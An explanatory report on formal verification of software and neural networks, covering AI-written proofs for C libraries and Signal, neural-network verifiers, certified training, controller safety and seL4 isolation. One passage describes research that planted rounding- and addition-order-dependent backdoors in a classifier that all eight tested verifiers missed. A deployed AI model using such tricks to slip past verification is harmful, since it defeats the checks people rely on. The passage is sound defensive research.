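Anthropic and the company Theorem have used binary verification on a much larger scale, as Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes. They began with fuzz tests. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes, and Google's OSS-Fuzz does this continuously for open-source libraries. A fuzz test is a short program that passes a block of bytes to some part of the library, its entry point. The test requires only that no block of bytes should make the library crash, and doesn't record the right answers.

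That expectation is already close to a theorem. Anthropic and Theorem converted the fuzz tests into formal specifications of roughly this form:

for every input shorter than 64 MB, running the binary on that input ends in a normal exit

A normal exit excludes crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions (checks that programmers add to catch situations that should never occur), according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

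A theorem based on a fuzz test applies only to inputs that the test accepts. The public fuzz test for cJSON, a C library for reading and writing JSON data, exits immediately unless the last byte of its input is zero, which is how C marks the end of a text. A theorem based on this test would not cover a program that passes cJSON a text with no zero at the end, in which case the library could read past the end of the text and crash.

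The same library shows why a proof for all inputs is harder than it looks. JSON allows lists inside lists, and cJSON handles an inner list with a function that calls itself. An input of 60 million opening brackets would make most programs written this way run out of stack memory. By default, cJSON rejects input nested more than 1,000 levels deep, and a proof has to show that this limit works and that 1,000 levels fit in the available stack. Fuzzers might never test the limit because they tend to try short inputs, which run faster.

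Claude proved theorems of this kind for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, or about two per library. The theorems give no guarantee about code that none of these entry points reaches. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, with around 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions. That is about 33 lines of proof per instruction.

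The attempt to prove these theorems also uncovered hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, and Claude wrote fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Trying to prove code correct exposes such bugs because a proof has to cover every case. Suppose a parser counts items in a 16-bit variable, which returns to zero after 65,535. A fuzzer would have to generate a file with 65,536 items to trigger the overflow. An agent writing a proof has to show that the count doesn't overflow, and it can't, because the claim is false.

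The bug fixes may be more useful than the theorems, because few people run the binaries that the theorems cover. Anthropic and Theorem compiled the libraries for RISC-V and linked them statically, so each binary contains its own copy of all the library code it needs, including musl. As Anthropic acknowledges, most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM and load glibc separately when the program starts. The model also leaves out multithreading and assumes that the hardware works properly.

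A bug in the C source will often appear in both the RISC-V and the x86 binary, but a proof about one does not carry over to the other. C's char type, for example, holds one byte. On RISC-V Linux it normally ranges from 0 to 255, and on x86 Linux from −128 to 127. Suppose a program uses a char to index a table of 256 entries. If the byte is 255, the RISC-V program reads the last entry, while the x86 program reads position −1, which is outside the table. A proof that the RISC-V program never reads outside the table would be correct, but the x86 program would still have a memory error.

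In two other cases, Anthropic and Theorem looked at more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the format.

The researchers also produced a new interpreter in Rust for a subset of Python, with a Verus proof that it follows the semantics of CPython, the main implementation of Python. Since Python has no precise definition, the proof can only show that the interpreter matches someone's account of what CPython does. To compare it with CPython itself, they ran both on more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, leaving about 850 disagreements, which OpenNET describes as known edge cases.

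### Security properties of Signal

In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported proofs of properties much more ambitious than the absence of crashes for libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the app Signal. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced the result, and *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

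Signal's protocol has two main parts. In the handshake, called PQXDH, two people's phones agree on a secret key, using methods intended to resist future quantum computers as well as present-day ones. The Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys as the two people exchange messages. The proofs establish these properties:

- **Handshake secrecy** means that an eavesdropper can't learn the key that the two phones agree on.
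- **Authentication** means that a message comes from the person it appears to come from.
- **Forward secrecy** means that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security** means that the conversation can become private again after a theft, once the phones have exchanged fresh key material that the thief doesn't have.

Cryptographers had long proved such properties about protocols on paper, but a programmer can implement a sound protocol badly. Chaudhuri and colleagues say their proofs are the first to connect guarantees about a protocol to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. They worked with the compiled binary for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM design found in most phones.

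The proofs are of two kinds. In a symbolic proof, encryption behaves like a perfect locked box. The attacker can intercept, copy and rearrange messages, but can't learn anything from a box without its key. A computational proof is more realistic, because it allows the attacker to guess and to do calculations on the encrypted data. It typically shows that

chance of breaking the protocol ≤ chance of breaking one of its ingredients + a tiny remainder

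The proof assumes that the cryptographic primitives, such as the encryption scheme and the method of agreeing on keys, are secure, since nobody knows how to prove this for the ones in common use. If someone found a fast way to break one, the theorem would still be true but would no longer show that messages are safe. The computational proofs about Signal cover attackers with ordinary computers. The secrecy of the handshake against a quantum attacker rests on a symbolic proof, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), so that result depends on a more idealised model of encryption.

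People guided an AI agent that wrote the specifications, and then teams of agents searched for proofs on their own. The work took four weeks and produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean. Nobody has to read those lines, but they depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics, where a mistake could undermine the result. Proofs about other programs can reuse much of a processor semantics, so the next project on AArch64 may have less new material to review.

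The binary was a small command-line program that uses libsignal to set up one-to-one conversations and exchange messages. It included only part of the library, and the proofs leave out key generation. This omission is significant because an attacker who can guess a key doesn't need to break the protocol. In 2008 researchers discovered that a change to Debian, a version of Linux, had limited its cryptographic software to a few tens of thousands of possible keys of each type. A proof that assumes properly random keys wouldn't reveal a fault like that.

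To test whether the theorems could detect real mistakes, the researchers put two historical bugs back into copies of the program. The agents then proved that each copy violated one of the symbolic security theorems. This is stronger evidence than a failure to prove the theorem, since the agents might have overlooked a proof. It also rules out the worst kind of vacuous specification, one that any program would satisfy. However, the test covered only two bugs and only the symbolic theorems.

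### How the cost has changed

For decades the main obstacle to proofs about existing code was the labour. Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier, which grew out of research around 2000, reduced it by proving very little about each program. It checks whether device drivers, the programs that operate hardware such as printers, follow Windows' rules, such as not releasing a lock they don't hold. The tool replaces the driver with a simplified program whose variables are all true or false, and explores every path through it. If it finds a violation that the real driver couldn't commit, it adds detail to the simplified program and tries again. Driver developers don't have to write any proofs, because the same rules apply to every driver.

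Proving more took far more work. From 2007 to 2010, Microsoft and several German research groups tried to verify Hyper-V, the software that lets one Windows server run several operating systems at once. It had about 100,000 lines of C and 5,000 lines of assembly. The researchers wrote annotations in the code, such as preconditions and invariants, and used an automatic solver to try to prove that the code satisfied them. They verified parts of Hyper-V but never finished the whole. The seL4 team did finish verifying a kernel, but it was less than a tenth of the size and they had designed it for proof. Even so, Langley (2026) recalls in *We have proof automation now* that the team spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and implementing the kernel.

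AI took over the proof writing in stages. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by the verification company Galois, reports that an earlier version of Claude Code could complete many difficult steps but needed an expert as its "project manager". Engineers at Amazon Web Services wrote all their proofs for the encryption scheme ML-KEM by hand, according to the company's slides (2026). For the related signature scheme ML-DSA, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the ML-KEM code and proof to work from.

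| Code | Size of the code | Lines of proof | Who wrote the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | 8,700 lines of C | More than 170,000 | People |
| A central routine of ML-KEM | About 500 lines | 300 to 400 | People |
| xv6 kernel | 8,725 instructions | 1.6 million | AI agents, with close guidance |
| Typical binary in Anthropic's study | 18,000 instructions | 600,000 | Claude |

These numbers are a poor guide to difficulty. The ML-KEM proof is short partly because people wrote it, using commands that each carry out many proof steps, while an agent has little reason to be brief. Even the count for one project can be uncertain. DeepMind's announcement of the Signal result mentions over three million lines, about half the figure in the technical paper.

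Verification also still requires human labour. The xv6 researchers designed the overall plan and the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. Tolmach and Klaus observe that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make.

### When the code changes

A proof applies to one version of a program, and most programs change every week. Even a new compiler version can invalidate a proof about a binary, because the compiler may choose different registers or reorder the instructions. Proofs about source code still hold after a compiler upgrade, provided the new compiler is correct.

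According to slides from Lean (2026), proofs by the automatic solvers of the Hyper-V period were too brittle for verifying whole programs, because small changes to the code sent the solver down a different path. Proofs that people write step by step can be brittle too, and the seL4 team put a lot of effort into organising theirs to make updates easier.

Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured how often a proof still works after a code change that doesn't affect what the program computes. They took 185 small programming tasks in Lean and produced 458 altered versions of the code. For each one, Lean checked a proof that the old and new versions give the same answer for every input. Mandiga and Li then tried the original proof of correctness, unchanged, on the new code.

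The human-written proofs came from the benchmark that supplied the tasks. Three language models specialised in theorem proving, each with 7 to 32 billion weights, wrote the AI proofs.

| Change to the code | Survival of human-written proofs | Survival of AI-written proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Give the result a name before returning it | 100% | 100% |
| Move the whole body into a helper function | 2.2% | 10.0% to 25.0% |
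| Move one branch of an "if" into a helper function | 18.2% | 20.0% to 25.0% |
| Swap the two sides of an operation, such as a + b | 18.2% | 54.5% to 60.6% |
| Reverse an "if" and exchange its branches | 66.7% | 87.5% to 100% |

Moving code into a helper function breaks so many proofs because 45 of the 46 human-written ones begin by replacing the function's name with its definition. If the body has moved, that definition is only a call to the helper, so the next step has nothing to simplify. Some of the AI proofs avoid the problem because they have Lean compute the function's value, which expands the helper's definition automatically.

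The human and AI proofs in the table mostly concern different tasks. When Mandiga and Li compared them on tasks for which both existed, the AI proofs still survived more often, by 15.6 to 20.3 percentage points. But there were only 21 to 25 such tasks, all short and without recursion, and the people who wrote the human proofs meant to show that the tasks were solvable, not to give examples of durable proofs. The models also produced a valid proof for at most 16.4% of all tasks, even with five attempts at each.

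Many broken proofs are easy to fix. For failures that involved a helper function, Mandiga and Li tried inserting a single name, such as the helper's, at a fixed place in the proof. This repaired 51 of the 54 eligible human-written proofs but only 58 of the 85 eligible AI-written ones, although the AI-written proofs had broken less often.

Researchers have been building tools for harder repairs since before language models could write proofs. PUMPKIN PATCH, from 2018, uses a person's fix to one proof after a change to derive a patch for others that the same change broke. Its successor, PUMPKIN Pi, converts proofs when a programmer replaces one representation of data with an equivalent one. Baldur, from 2023, prompts a language model with the failed proof and the checker's error message to generate a new proof. Langley suggests that this kind of automation may make carefully organised proofs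 much less important, since an agent can write another one.

If an edit doesn't change the code's output for any input, an engineer could keep the original proof and add a short proof that the old and new code are equivalent. Together, the two proofs show that the new code meets the specification. Mandiga and Li's automatic method proved this equivalence for nearly every change except swapped operations, where it succeeded in only 50 of 122 cases. Most of those failures involved recursive functions, for which the proof often needs induction.

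This doesn't work when the programmer meant to change the program's behaviour, because the specification then has to change as well. In the liblzma project, agents went through 1,595 sessions on a single decoding function. They updated the proofs as the specifications changed, but a person had to approve every specification change.

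## Proving properties of a trained neural network

Engineers can also verify a trained neural network without changing its weights. In some ways this is easier than verifying a C library, because a network without loops needs no invariants and the search for a proof is automatic. An engineer gives the network to a program called a verifier, along with a range of inputs and a property the outputs should have. The verifier then proves that the property holds for every input in the range, finds an input that breaks it, or stops without an answer.

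The engineer still has to choose the property, and since learned tasks rarely have a complete specification, it is usually a narrow one.

### Robustness and rules

The most common choice is local robustness. Suppose an image classifier gives every class a score and answers with the highest. It is locally robust at an image x₀, with radius r, if no image within distance r of x₀ gets a different answer. Distance here usually means the largest change to any one colour value, so with r = 2 every value may rise or fall by up to 2 on the scale from 0 to 255. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, which makes about 10^2,147 images to cover. If c is the right class, the verifier has to show that, for every other class j and every image in the region,

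score of c − score of j > 0

The problem therefore reduces to finding a reliable lower bound on a number. The resulting guarantee covers only images close to one particular image, so a new photograph taken by a car needs its own proof.

Engineers can state more useful rules when the inputs are physical quantities rather than pixels. The standard example is ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its 45 small networks approximate a table of scores that took up more than two gigabytes. Each network receives five numbers, which describe the distance, direction, heading and speeds of the two aircraft. It returns a score for each of five pieces of advice, such as "turn hard left" or "clear of conflict", and the system chooses the advice with the lowest score. One of the ten rules written for these networks is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest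 score when the other aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards this one.

Engineers can sometimes describe the inputs to an image problem with physical quantities. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark that joins an image generator to a network for steering an aircraft along a taxiway. The generator turns the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that vary the surroundings, into a camera image, and the steering network responds to that image. The property to be proved is that the response stays close to a simple linear formula. Several verifiers settled all 60 queries, proving 59 and refuting one. But the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may record others.

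### Intervals, lines and cases

A tiny network shows how verifiers work. It takes a number x between 0 and 1 and computes

```
h1 = ReLU(x)
h2 = ReLU(x)
y  = h1 − h2
```

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a network's output y stays between −0.1 and 0.1. The network has two rectified linear units (ReLUs), where ReLU(x) = max(0, x), and y is the difference between their outputs. The two units are identical, so y is always 0.

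The method that takes the least computation is interval bound propagation, which computes a lower and an upper bound on the value of each unit, one layer at a time. Since x is between 0 and 1, so are h1 and h2. Their difference, y, must then lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove anything useful, because the calculation ignores that h1 and h2 come from the same x and so allows h1 to be 1 while h2 is 0.

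Splitting the input range tightens the bounds on y. If x is between 0 and 0.5, both units also lie in that range, so y lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. The bounds on y are the same if x is between 0.5 and 1. Ten pieces would narrow the interval to [−0.1, 0.1], which is enough. But an image with 3,072 colour values has 3,072 ranges to split, and halving each one once produces 2^3,072 pieces.

A method called CROWN keeps the dependence on x. It bounds each unit with straight-line formulas instead of constants, and substitutes backwards through the layers until the bounds on the output are formulas in the original input. Here x is never negative, so ReLU(x) is exactly x, and

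y = x − x = 0

The lines are exact only if the input to the ReLU always has the same sign. If x can be anything from −1 to 1, the graph of ReLU bends at 0, and CROWN encloses it between two lines:

s·x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

The slope s can be any number from 0 to 1. To get an upper limit on y, the verifier uses the upper line for h1 and the lower line for h2, which gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − s·x. If s is 0 or 1, this shows only that y ≤ 1, which is no better than the limit from intervals. If s is 1/2, the terms in x cancel and y ≤ 1/2. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slope for every unit in the network to get the tightest limit it can.

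A bound of one half is still too loose, so the verifier uses branch-and-bound. It picks a ReLU unit and splits the problem into two cases, depending on whether the unit's input is negative. If x < 0, both units return 0, and if x ≥ 0, both return x. In both cases y = 0, so a single split proves the exact answer. A large network may need a huge number of cases, but the verifier can drop a case as soon as the bounds prove the property for that case. Given enough time, branch-and-bound always reaches an answer for ReLU networks, whereas bounds alone may not.

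Intervals get much looser with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, split a verifier's work between two graphics processors (GPUs) in a way that forced it to use intervals for some inner layers. The bounds stayed practically the same on a two-layer network but moved by about 750 or more on a six-layer one. Splitting the work differently kept the bounds identical and cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. Memory matters because standard verifiers must fit the weights and the coefficients of all those lines on a single GPU.

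### Reluplex and the worst case

Verifying networks like these became practical with Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017 and tested on ACAS Xu. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex first ignores the rule that ties each ReLU's output to its input, then repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a unit into two cases only when the repairs keep failing.

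Delaying the splits is important because an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units. If each can be on or off, there are 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Any one combination is easy to check because the network is a linear formula within it.

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every network. Their proof converts logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle might ask for true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a network can compute

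1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. The network also has to reject in-between values such as a = 0.5. For a between 0 and 1, the expression a − ReLU(2a − 1) is 0 only when a is exactly 0 or 1, so the property can require it to be 0. A verifier that could quickly find an input meeting all these conditions, or prove that there is none, could quickly solve any such puzzle, and decades of work have produced no method that always does.

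This result concerns the worst case, and the networks people train may be much easier to verify. The first runs on the ACAS Xu rules took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 standard queries within the limit of 116 seconds each, and the winner settled many of them in about two seconds.

### The 2026 competition

Those times come from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition in which the organisers run each team's verifier on hardware of equal cost. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. α,β-CROWN, the 2026 winner, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound. It settled 3,164 (94%) of the 3,373 queries in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

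The average hides large differences between networks. These are some of the winner's results:

| Networks | Weights and other parameters | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
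| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The property to be proved for VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, is local robustness. The vision transformers are about 1,800 times smaller, yet more than a third of their queries remained undecided. Transformers multiply computed values together, and straight lines approximate these products less closely than they approximate a ReLU. The choice of queries also matters, because the team that supplied the transformers had removed the queries that a simple method could prove, while some of the VGG-16 queries change only a single pixel.

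Many of the changes the proofs cover are very small. One benchmark tests whether a classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre. The winning verifier proved this for 93 of 100 queries, which is good evidence about the verifier but little evidence about a robot that drives across a room.

A verifier's answer also gives less assurance than a Lean proof, because it usually comes without a proof that a separate checker can examine. Users therefore have to trust the verifier, and verifiers have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94 penalties for answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer queries, while no other tool reported more than 123. Nobody could refute the additional claims, but the benchmark's designers had removed most of the queries with known counterexamples,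 so an error could easily have gone unnoticed.

Two benchmarks check verifiers' answers by using queries whose answers the designers already know, including some with counterexamples that are hard to find. Vibecheck, the tool that placed second, had no penalties in the main track even though its developers wrote it with Claude Code in two months. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require verifiers to supply proofs.

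### Language models

In the competition's main text benchmark, the verifiers check only a classifier with about 4,000 parameters. The classifier takes as input a list of numbers that an unverified language model, Sentence-BERT, produces from each sentence. One such classifier detects when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. For each test sentence, the designers generated rewordings with the same meaning and drew the smallest box that contained all their lists of numbers. The verifiers try to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

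The best verifiers settled all 1,080 queries, refuting 662 of them. Those counterexamples don't necessarily show that the network fails on real text, since a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. The proofs may also miss some rewordings, because one that nobody generated may fall outside the box.

GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, is about as far as anyone has taken these methods. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether the model's choice of next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the input text shift slightly, and reports success on 40% of samples for shifts of up to 0.002. This falls short of a formal guarantee because the method estimates how much the output can vary and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor, and the evidence that the factor is large enough comes from tests. With a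 factor of 1.5, the method succeeded on 54% of samples, but some of its verdicts were wrong. With a factor of 2, random sampling and deliberate attacks exposed no wrong verdicts.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, obtained rigorous bounds on GPT-2 one layer at a time, bounding the difference between the layer's values and those of a simpler substitute. They say their verifiers do not yet scale to the full model. Even a perfect verifier would often fail to prove GPT-2 robust, because replacing a single word with a synonym changed the model's next token in 21% of their tests.

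Current language models are thousands of times larger. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), solvers and bounding methods apply only to small networks so far, but the paper predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. Other researchers have sought a weaker guarantee. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to bound the probability of rare unsafe behaviour, though some input could still cause it.

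### Training a network to be provable

If a network is too hard to verify, its developers can train another that is easier to verify. Ordinary training only reduces the error on the training examples. Certified training also computes bounds on the outputs for all the inputs near each example, often using intervals, and adjusts the weights to improve the worst value those bounds allow. With the resulting weights, even a crude method of computing bounds gives fairly tight ones.

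This reduces accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks built with a recent method of this kind on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each image.

| Images | Largest change to a colour value | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
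| CIFAR-10, wider network | 2 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Networks trained only for accuracy classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A developer who wants proofs that hold when every pixel value can change by up to 8 out of 255 gives up well over a third of those correct answers and gets a proof for only about one image in three.

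The wider network is more accurate than the first, but the verifier proved it robust on fewer images. This may be partly because the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the images, some of which could well be robust.

Certified training is hardly a retrofit, since it produces a new network. It resembles the seL4 team's approach of designing their kernel to be verified, but the loss of usefulness is much greater for a network than for a kernel.

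### Safety of the whole vehicle

A proof that an ACAS Xu network satisfies its specification doesn't show that two aircraft will stay apart. The network's advice changes the aircraft's path, which changes the network's next input and therefore its next advice. A proof about the aircraft has to cover this whole loop.

One way to prove that a neural network controls a vehicle safely is to start with a set of possible positions and speeds and compute how it spreads as the network and the laws of motion act in turn. The set has to include every position the vehicle could reach, so the calculation rounds it outwards at each step, and the set eventually becomes too large to be useful in a proof. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) says that such guarantees typically last for seconds, whereas a cruise control has to be safe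 however long the trip is.

VerSAILLE starts with a control envelope, a rule that defines which actions are safe in each situation but leaves the choice between them open. People use KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for moving systems, to prove once that any controller that stays within the envelope is safe forever. The verifier then only has to show that the network stays within the envelope, without following the vehicle through time.

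Cruise control makes a good example. A car is closing on another at speed v, and the car in front keeps a constant speed. The network chooses an acceleration a, which applies for T seconds, and the brakes can reduce the closing speed by B metres per second every second. While the car is still closing in, a simple envelope is

gap > v·T + a·T²/2 + (v + a·T)²/(2B)

The first two terms on the right add up to the distance the car gains on the other during the T seconds. The last is the distance it then needs to brake. With v = 10, T = 0.5 and B = 8, accelerating at 2 metres per second per second requires a gap of more than 12.8 metres, holding the same speed requires more than 11.25, and full braking requires more than 6.25. At a gap of 12 metres, the network may therefore brake or hold its speed but may not accelerate at that rate.

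Every permitted action leaves the car enough room to brake, so it still has enough room at every later decision. Having enough room to brake is therefore an invariant, like a loop invariant in software. The verifier only has to prove that, for every gap and speed that satisfy the invariant, the network chooses an acceleration that the envelope permits, which means that the network refines the envelope. This query involves a single run of the network, but the resulting theorem covers a trip of any length.

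Most verifiers can't handle the query directly, because they accept only linear conditions and the envelope contains a square. Teuber and colleagues' second method, Mosaic, breaks the query into simpler pieces, replaces the curves with straight-line approximations and passes the pieces to an ordinary verifier. If the verifier finds a counterexample, Mosaic checks it against the exact condition, in a region where the network is linear, to see whether the approximation caused it.

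By combining the two methods, they proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios of a standard benchmark for vertical collision avoidance. In the unsafe scenarios, they could list all the regions where the network fails, which would help someone retrain it or decide when another controller should take over.

Like any proof about a whole car, this one depends on assumptions about the road and the sensors. In the cruise-control example, the assumptions are that the car in front never brakes and that the network receives the exact gap and speed.

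### Real numbers and real processors

Most verifiers prove theorems about a network that calculates with real numbers. The network that people run uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. A 32-bit floating-point number cannot hold 2^24 + 1, so a processor rounds it to 2^24. As a result,

(2^24 + 1) − 2^24 = 0, but (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 = 1

The order of additions can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of images in a batch. Some verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but this only ensures that their theorem holds for the real-number network.

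Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed how far the two networks can differ. They added a few units to a network that recognises handwritten digits. The extra units perform sums like the one above and make the network give wrong answers if the result indicates a particular precision or order of addition. One altered network was right on 98.11% of test images when a GPU processed them ten at a time, and on 0.11% when the same GPU processed them singly.

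None of the eight verifiers tested was reliable on the backdoored networks. All eight missed a backdoor that depends on numerical precision and the hardest of three that depend on the order of addition. The order-dependent backdoor they all missed didn't activate in any of the environments tested, but some permitted orders would trigger it.

Someone has to plant a backdoor like this. In a network that nobody has tampered with, rounding usually changes the scores very little, and the danger is mostly limited to inputs where two classes are nearly tied. Even so, VNN-COMP had to change its rules because of rounding. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the conditions by a small margin, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 organisers ran each counterexample on fixed software versions, and a counterexample that worked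 only within a small tolerance could no longer overrule a proof.

An engineer could close the gap between real-number proofs and rounded machine arithmetic by fixing the order of operations on the machine and having the verifier use the same order and rounding. Szász and colleagues note that interval bounds are then valid for the running network. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors are easier to limit. Either way, the proof covers only one way of running the network, much as Anthropic's proofs about RISC-V binaries do not cover the x86 versions. VerSAILLE's theorem is also about real numbers, so applying it to a running network requires accounting for rounding too.

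### After retraining

Retraining a network can change every weight, so a proof about the old weights no longer applies. Because a verifier generated that proof, an engineer can rerun the verifier on the new network instead of repairing the proof by hand. For small networks like ACAS Xu, this is often enough.

This takes more computing time for larger networks. The certified-training results above come from a study that tested six networks on 10,000 images each. The verifier reached its 1,000-second limit on 2,994 images, using about 35 days of computing without resolving those queries. A developer who retrains every week can't repeat that after each retraining.

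Some of the work in a proof can be reused after retraining. For the small network with x between −1 and 1, the verifier proved y = 0 by splitting on the sign of x. Suppose retraining changes the last line to y = h1 − 0.99·h2. The old result is now false, but the same split proves that y is at most 0.01, because y = 0 if x < 0 and y = 0.01·x if x ≥ 0. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea in a tool called IVAN, which keeps the splits that were useful for the old network and tries them on the new one. IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch on image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast on ACAS Xu. These networks had changed only slightly, though, and old splits are less likely to help after a long retraining.

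An engineer can also prove the property in advance for a range of weights. If the weight on h2 is anywhere from 0.99 to 1.01, y stays between −0.01 and 0.01, so the proof covers any retrained value in that range. The verifier NNV supports such proofs. But retraining changes all the weights at once, and bounds that allow for every combination of changes soon become too loose to prove anything.

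## Isolating legacy code with a small verified kernel

Engineers who can't prove an existing program correct can still limit the damage it can do. They run the program unchanged in an isolated compartment and prove that the code enforcing the isolation is correct. On most computers that code is the kernel, the part of the operating system that has full control of the hardware.

Linux is poorly suited to isolating legacy code because its kernel has around 20 million lines, and a bug in any of them can give an attacker control of the whole machine. A microkernel contains only the code needed to share the processor and memory among programs and pass messages between them. Device drivers, file systems and network code run outside it as ordinary programs, each isolated from the others. *The seL4 Microkernel* (Heiser, 2020) cites a study of critical Linux security flaws, which found that a microkernel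 design, even without any formal proof, would have eliminated 29% of them and made another 55% less than critical.

The microkernel seL4 now has 10,000 to 12,000 lines. According to a 2026 article also titled *seL4*, the first proof of its C code took 11 person-years, not counting reusable tools, and the proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. The article also explains why size matters so much: the effort of verification grows with the square of the size of the specification, so a specification twice as long takes about four times the work. Splitting a specification of size n into ten independent modules could at best reduce the effort to a tenth, because

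10 × (n/10)² = n²/10

A microkernel's functions depend on one another too much to split up like this, so its designers have to keep the whole kernel small.

### What the proofs about seL4 establish

The central theorem is that the C code refines an abstract specification of the kernel, a property called functional correctness. This rules out crashes and memory errors in the kernel, but the specification itself could still let one program overwrite another, so the researchers also proved theorems about which programs can affect which others.

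A program running on seL4 can use a region of memory or a message channel only if it holds a capability for it. A capability is a token, kept by the kernel, that names one object and lists what the holder may do with it. Engineers can use the capabilities in a system to derive a policy that lists which components may read from, write to or send messages to which others.

The integrity theorem guarantees that a component can change only the data that the policy lets it change. Suppose a camera program's only outside capability lets it send messages to a mission manager. Even if an attacker replaces all of the program's code, it can alter only its own memory, the manager's message buffer and the state of the thread that receives the message. A companion theorem guarantees that the camera program never gains more authority than the policy gives it.

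Confidentiality is harder to define, because a secret can leak without anyone reading it directly. The usual definition is noninterference: if two states of the machine look the same to an observer before a step, they must still look the same afterwards. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* illustrates this with two machines that each have a public and a private register. Say both public registers hold 0, while the private ones hold 0 and 1. An observer who sees only the public registers can't tell the machines apart. Now both run this line:

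```
if private = 1 then public := 1
```

The public registers now hold 0 and 1, so the observer can work out the private values. The line violates noninterference even though it never copies the private register.

These theorems carry over to the C code. On some processors they also extend to the binary, so the compiler doesn't have to be trusted. Automatic tools translate the C program and the compiled kernel into a common form and prove, piece by piece, that the two do the same thing.

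In 2026 Proofcraft completed seL4's confidentiality proof for 64-bit ARM processors (AArch64), adding to the existing proofs of functional correctness and integrity (*seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*). The result matters particularly for retrofits because it covers virtual machines, which are simulated computers that can each run a complete operating system such as Linux. Barry (2026) explains that the virtual processors these systems use were new to seL4's security proofs. They are hard to reason about because the kernel loads their contents into physical registers, where they can remain after it switches to another program. Before this result, anyone who ran legacy code in a virtual machine on seL4 relied on a part of the kernel that the security theorems did not cover.

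### What the proofs take for granted

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the parts of the kernel that the proofs assume are correct. These include about 340 lines of ARM assembly code, about 1,200 lines of startup code, and the management of the processor's caches. The proofs also assume that the hardware works as its model predicts.

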